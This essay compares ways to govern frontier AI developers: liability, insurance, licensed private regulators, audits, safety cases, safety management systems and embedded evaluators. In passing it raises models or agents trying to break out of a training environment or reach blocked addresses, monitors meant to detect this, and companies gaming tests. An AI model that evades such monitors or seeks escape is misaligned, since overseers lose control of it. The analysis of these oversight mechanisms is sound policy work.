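Liability applies after a model has caused damage. A company that must pay for that damage has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, and officials don't have to specify a method or choose a test in advance. Under Amodei's proposal, as described in InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), safety rules would add to existing liability, so a company that had followed them could still be sued.

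The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution if:

cost of precaution < fall in probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves society $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The company's staff may have other reasons to prevent the disaster, but legal liability gives them no further incentive to avoid damage beyond $20 billion.

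Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with more money than the AI company would charge it according to its risk. An insurer that covers a $2 billion loss and estimates a 1% chance of paying each year needs an annual premium of at least $20 million. A safeguard that halves that chance should save the company about $10 million a year. Insurers have improved safety before, for example by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity.

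*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a market for insuring AI agents might work. Many of the contributors work for insurers, and the lead author works for a company that specialises in AI underwriting. They expect the usual method, which sets premiums from years of past claims, to fail because AI changes too quickly. Insurers would instead use performance test results to set premiums, and would keep testing and monitoring their customers. Because test scores would affect premiums, companies would have much the same reason to game the tests as before.

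Unlike an official, an insurer has its own money at stake, and it can change its test without new legislation. But insurers may be poor judges of the risk for now. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

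Insurance also depends on customers not all having losses at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million, and if the losses are unrelated, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same model and a single defect would cause all their losses together, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

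The proposals for the largest disasters are a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, special liability rules and government backstops. American nuclear operators already have a shared scheme that would provide roughly $16 billion after an accident, and their liability is limited to that amount. Such a pool gives each member a reason to watch the others, but no member has a financial reason to prevent losses above the limit, which fall on victims or taxpayers.

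An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, SB 3444, would instead exempt frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic opposed it. If a legislature combined that liability exemption with Anthropic's draft, nobody could halt a model for property damage below $1 billion or recover losses from property damage above that amount.

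Liability, like a penalty for a high incident count, can discourage a company from looking for harm. Reed and colleagues observe that close monitoring creates evidence against the company, while a company that monitors less can plausibly claim ignorance. A court can reduce this incentive by treating poor monitoring as negligence, but then it has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

### Licensed private regulators

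*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. The government would set the required results, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed would lose its licence. The scheme is meant to make up for the government's lack of expertise and speed, since a private firm can pay engineers market salaries and change its tests in a week.

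The government would still have to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. Suppose two regulators oversee five developers each. Each year, each of the careful regulator's clients has a 1% chance of a serious accident, and each of the careless one's has a 5% chance. After five years, or 25 client-years, the chance that a regulator's clients have had no serious accidents is 78% for the careful regulator (0.99<sup>25</sup>) and 28% for the careless one (0.95<sup>25</sup>), which has probably also been cheaper. Inspecting the private regulators' work would help, but the government would need some of the expertise it was trying to do without.

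California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have applied a version of the idea by having the state designate private bodies to certify developers. As introduced, it offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would have weakened developers' financial incentive to prevent harm, so a certifier's error could have both approved a developer that should have failed and shielded it from some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

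Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks, management and precautions are adequate. The bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require these organisations to be licensed, and it defines catastrophic risk by much the same figures of 50 people or $1 billion. In this bill the figures describe what the precautions are meant to prevent, so an assessor can criticise weak precautions well before anyone can show that a disaster is imminent.

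Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. They had not published the full text of the new version as of late November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton quotes a professor who expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation.

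### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would certify themselves and need no licence. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A ban on paying for good results does not remove the auditor's fear of losing next year's contract, a problem that random assignment and central payment reduced in the Gujarat experiment.

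A legislature could copy Gujarat's remedy by making developers pay into a common fund and letting a regulator assign the auditors. But Gujarat had many firms able to measure factory smoke, while few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and several of those already work for more than one of the companies they would assess. The FRONTIER Act takes a more modest approach, with a yearly government report on whether the auditors are still independent of the developers.

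Another weakness is that two audits may reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. To address this, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues for frontier AI auditing defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

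The assurance levels let a reader compare how thorough two audits were. They do not grade the company's safety, since an auditor with excellent access might establish with high confidence that a company is careless. A company might advertise a high level as a safety rating, so an audit report would need to state the assurance level and the findings separately.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes using financial self-regulation as a model for AI. American brokers must generally belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and fines them under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Libertarian critics consider such a body effectively a regulator, with fewer constitutional limits than a government agency. Established firms can also influence the rules that new competitors must follow.

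The objection applies most strongly to a single compulsory body. Hadfield and Clark's scheme has several private regulators so that developers can leave a bad one, but that also lets developers look for a lenient one. A legislature has to choose between the risk of leniency and the risk that a single body shuts out newcomers. Leniency seems the bigger risk with frontier developers, because there are so few of them that losing one client could ruin a private regulator. New companies building ordinary products have more to fear from being shut out.

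### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring one before a major training run continues. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, a requirement introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

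The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not break into outside systems during training", and divides it into smaller claims that it can support separately. These might be that the test environment has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and that staff would stop the run before the model succeeded. The developer then gives evidence for each, such as the results of a deliberate attempt to break out, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument.

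Fixed tests may suit one model and be meaningless for another. Regulators can avoid this problem by having each developer argue that its model is safe. One developer can cite its model's limited capabilities and another its safeguards, and the regulator compares the arguments instead of requiring the same score from both.

The evidence still consists largely of test results, monitoring rates and staff reports, with all their weaknesses. A case's structure can also hide how uncertainty accumulates. If the case needs four independent claims to be true and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they should be only about 81% confident in the whole (0.95<sup>4</sup>).

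The developer also writes the safety case to obtain permission, so it may look only for evidence in favour. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared and checked the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

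OpenAI's timing would expose risks that a review before release misses, but would also put pressure on the reviewers. If a training run uses 20,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a pause costs about $1 million a day. The developer would have good reason to prepare its case early, but might also resent a reviewer who asked for another experiment. The reviewer would also be judging a partly trained model whose abilities could change when training resumed.

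Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests countering one-sided arguments by having outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish what they find. For example, a developer that claimed its monitors covered every internal use of a model would have to let an evaluator look for uses they did not cover. The method depends on the developer making precise claims, and a developer may make vaguer claims if it expects someone to test them.

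### Two kinds of oversight from aviation

According to The Decoder, Amodei also compares his plan for compulsory testing to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, because an aircraft must pass technical inspections before its maker can sell it. This kind of certification suits a product that stays the same after approval.

Airlines also have to run a safety management system, which applies the plan-do-check-act cycle to hazards. Many analyse their flight recordings for warning signs, such as aircraft that approach a runway too fast. If these approaches rise from two to five per 100 landings at one airport, the airline can change its procedures before an aircraft runs off the runway. The regulator inspects how the airline finds and handles such problems.

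An AI developer could similarly track how many times per 1,000 runs its agents try to reach a blocked address. This rate would be hard to compare with a rival's, because the two companies might use agents for very different work. But a rise from two to five within one company, under the same definition and monitoring, would be a reason to investigate. Continuous oversight therefore reduces the need for a common measure across companies. Reed and colleagues argue for something similar when they call for reviewers to have real-time access to logs and test results, with supervisory AI doing much of the work.

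Aviation regulators know which warning signs matter because investigators have studied accidents for decades. Nobody yet knows whether AI agents that try more blocked addresses are more likely to cause a disaster. If the developer's managers choose the warning signs, they may choose ones that make the company look good.

A well-designed safety management system can also exist mainly on paper. In 2024, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported that the company's safety management procedures followed the official framework, but found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Inspectors who only compared the documents with the framework would have found little wrong.

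### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That month Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model come too late to catch incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of these evaluators, but the attack supports its argument.

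Anthropic has done the most so far. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

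METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers need to know an evaluator's tier because a lack of bad news from the lowest tier proves much less.

With resident evaluators, a company cannot prepare for a single test date, and the evaluators can change what they look at when they find something suspicious. But METR's first big assessment of Anthropic relied on uncertain estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. The evaluators had no direct measure of danger, although they had better evidence than outsiders.

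Six evaluators may be too few. Anthropic compares giving them employee-level access to bank supervision, in which officials station examiners at the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would treat their findings as pilot results and watch whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

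Payment is another weak point. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not meet this condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would make the evaluators more independent but could limit their numbers.

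OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November for a first phase of assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord, which promised less than Altman did, and as complementing its safety cases. The first phase may still lead to wider access.

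Both programmes are voluntary, so a company can narrow the access or end it. Amodei's November principles would legally require all frontier developers to provide employee-like access. He would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

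The proposals leave much of the practical work to others. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June policy proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds and the institutions that would carry out assessments. Anyone drafting a duty to admit evaluators would have to settle the same matters, including who qualifies, how many evaluators each company must admit and what happens when an evaluator objects to a training run.

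### Where the proxies go

Some of these proposals replace a proxy with the harm itself, but most transfer the choice of proxy from a legislature to someone else.

| Proposal | Problem it reduces | What someone must still measure | Effect on proxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome rule with a human standard | Officials cannot judge how an agent works | Errors by the agent and by comparable people | Removes them for frequent, visible errors |
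| Court order above $1 billion or 50 casualties | A test score or compute total may not reflect danger | The chance of a future disaster | Moves them into court |
| Liability | Officials do not know the best precaution | Damage and its cause | Removes them up to what the company can pay |
| Insurance | One company cannot pay for a large loss | The chance and size of losses | Moves them to the insurer |
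| Licensed private regulators and audits | Government lacks expertise | The quality of the private regulators | Moves them to private firms |
| Safety cases | One test does not suit every model | The evidence for each claim | Moves them into the developer's argument |
| Safety management systems | Figures differ between companies | Warning signs and their link to accidents | Moves them to trends within a company |
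| Resident evaluators | Outsiders see too little, too late | Whatever the evaluators think important | Moves them to the evaluators' judgement |

Liability and strict outcome rules work best for harms that are frequent, traceable to a system, and affordable for the company to compensate. Wrong refunds and discriminatory loan decisions can fit this description. A regulator who can count these harms has little need for a compute threshold or a written test.

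Every proposal still needs proxies for a disaster that has never happened. Moving the proxy can still be worthwhile if the people who choose it know more than a legislature, can replace it quickly and do not depend on the company for their income. Anthropic's draft does badly on these criteria, because a judge would rule on evidence from officials who could not set standards and from evaluators whom the developer may pay. Licensed assessors would do better if someone other than the developer chose them.

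Resident evaluators with guaranteed funding and a right to publish would be the hardest alternative to game, because a company cannot easily train a model to satisfy a person who may ask about anything. However, their findings would not be comparable across companies. Two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same practice at different companies, and neither company would have known the standard in advance.
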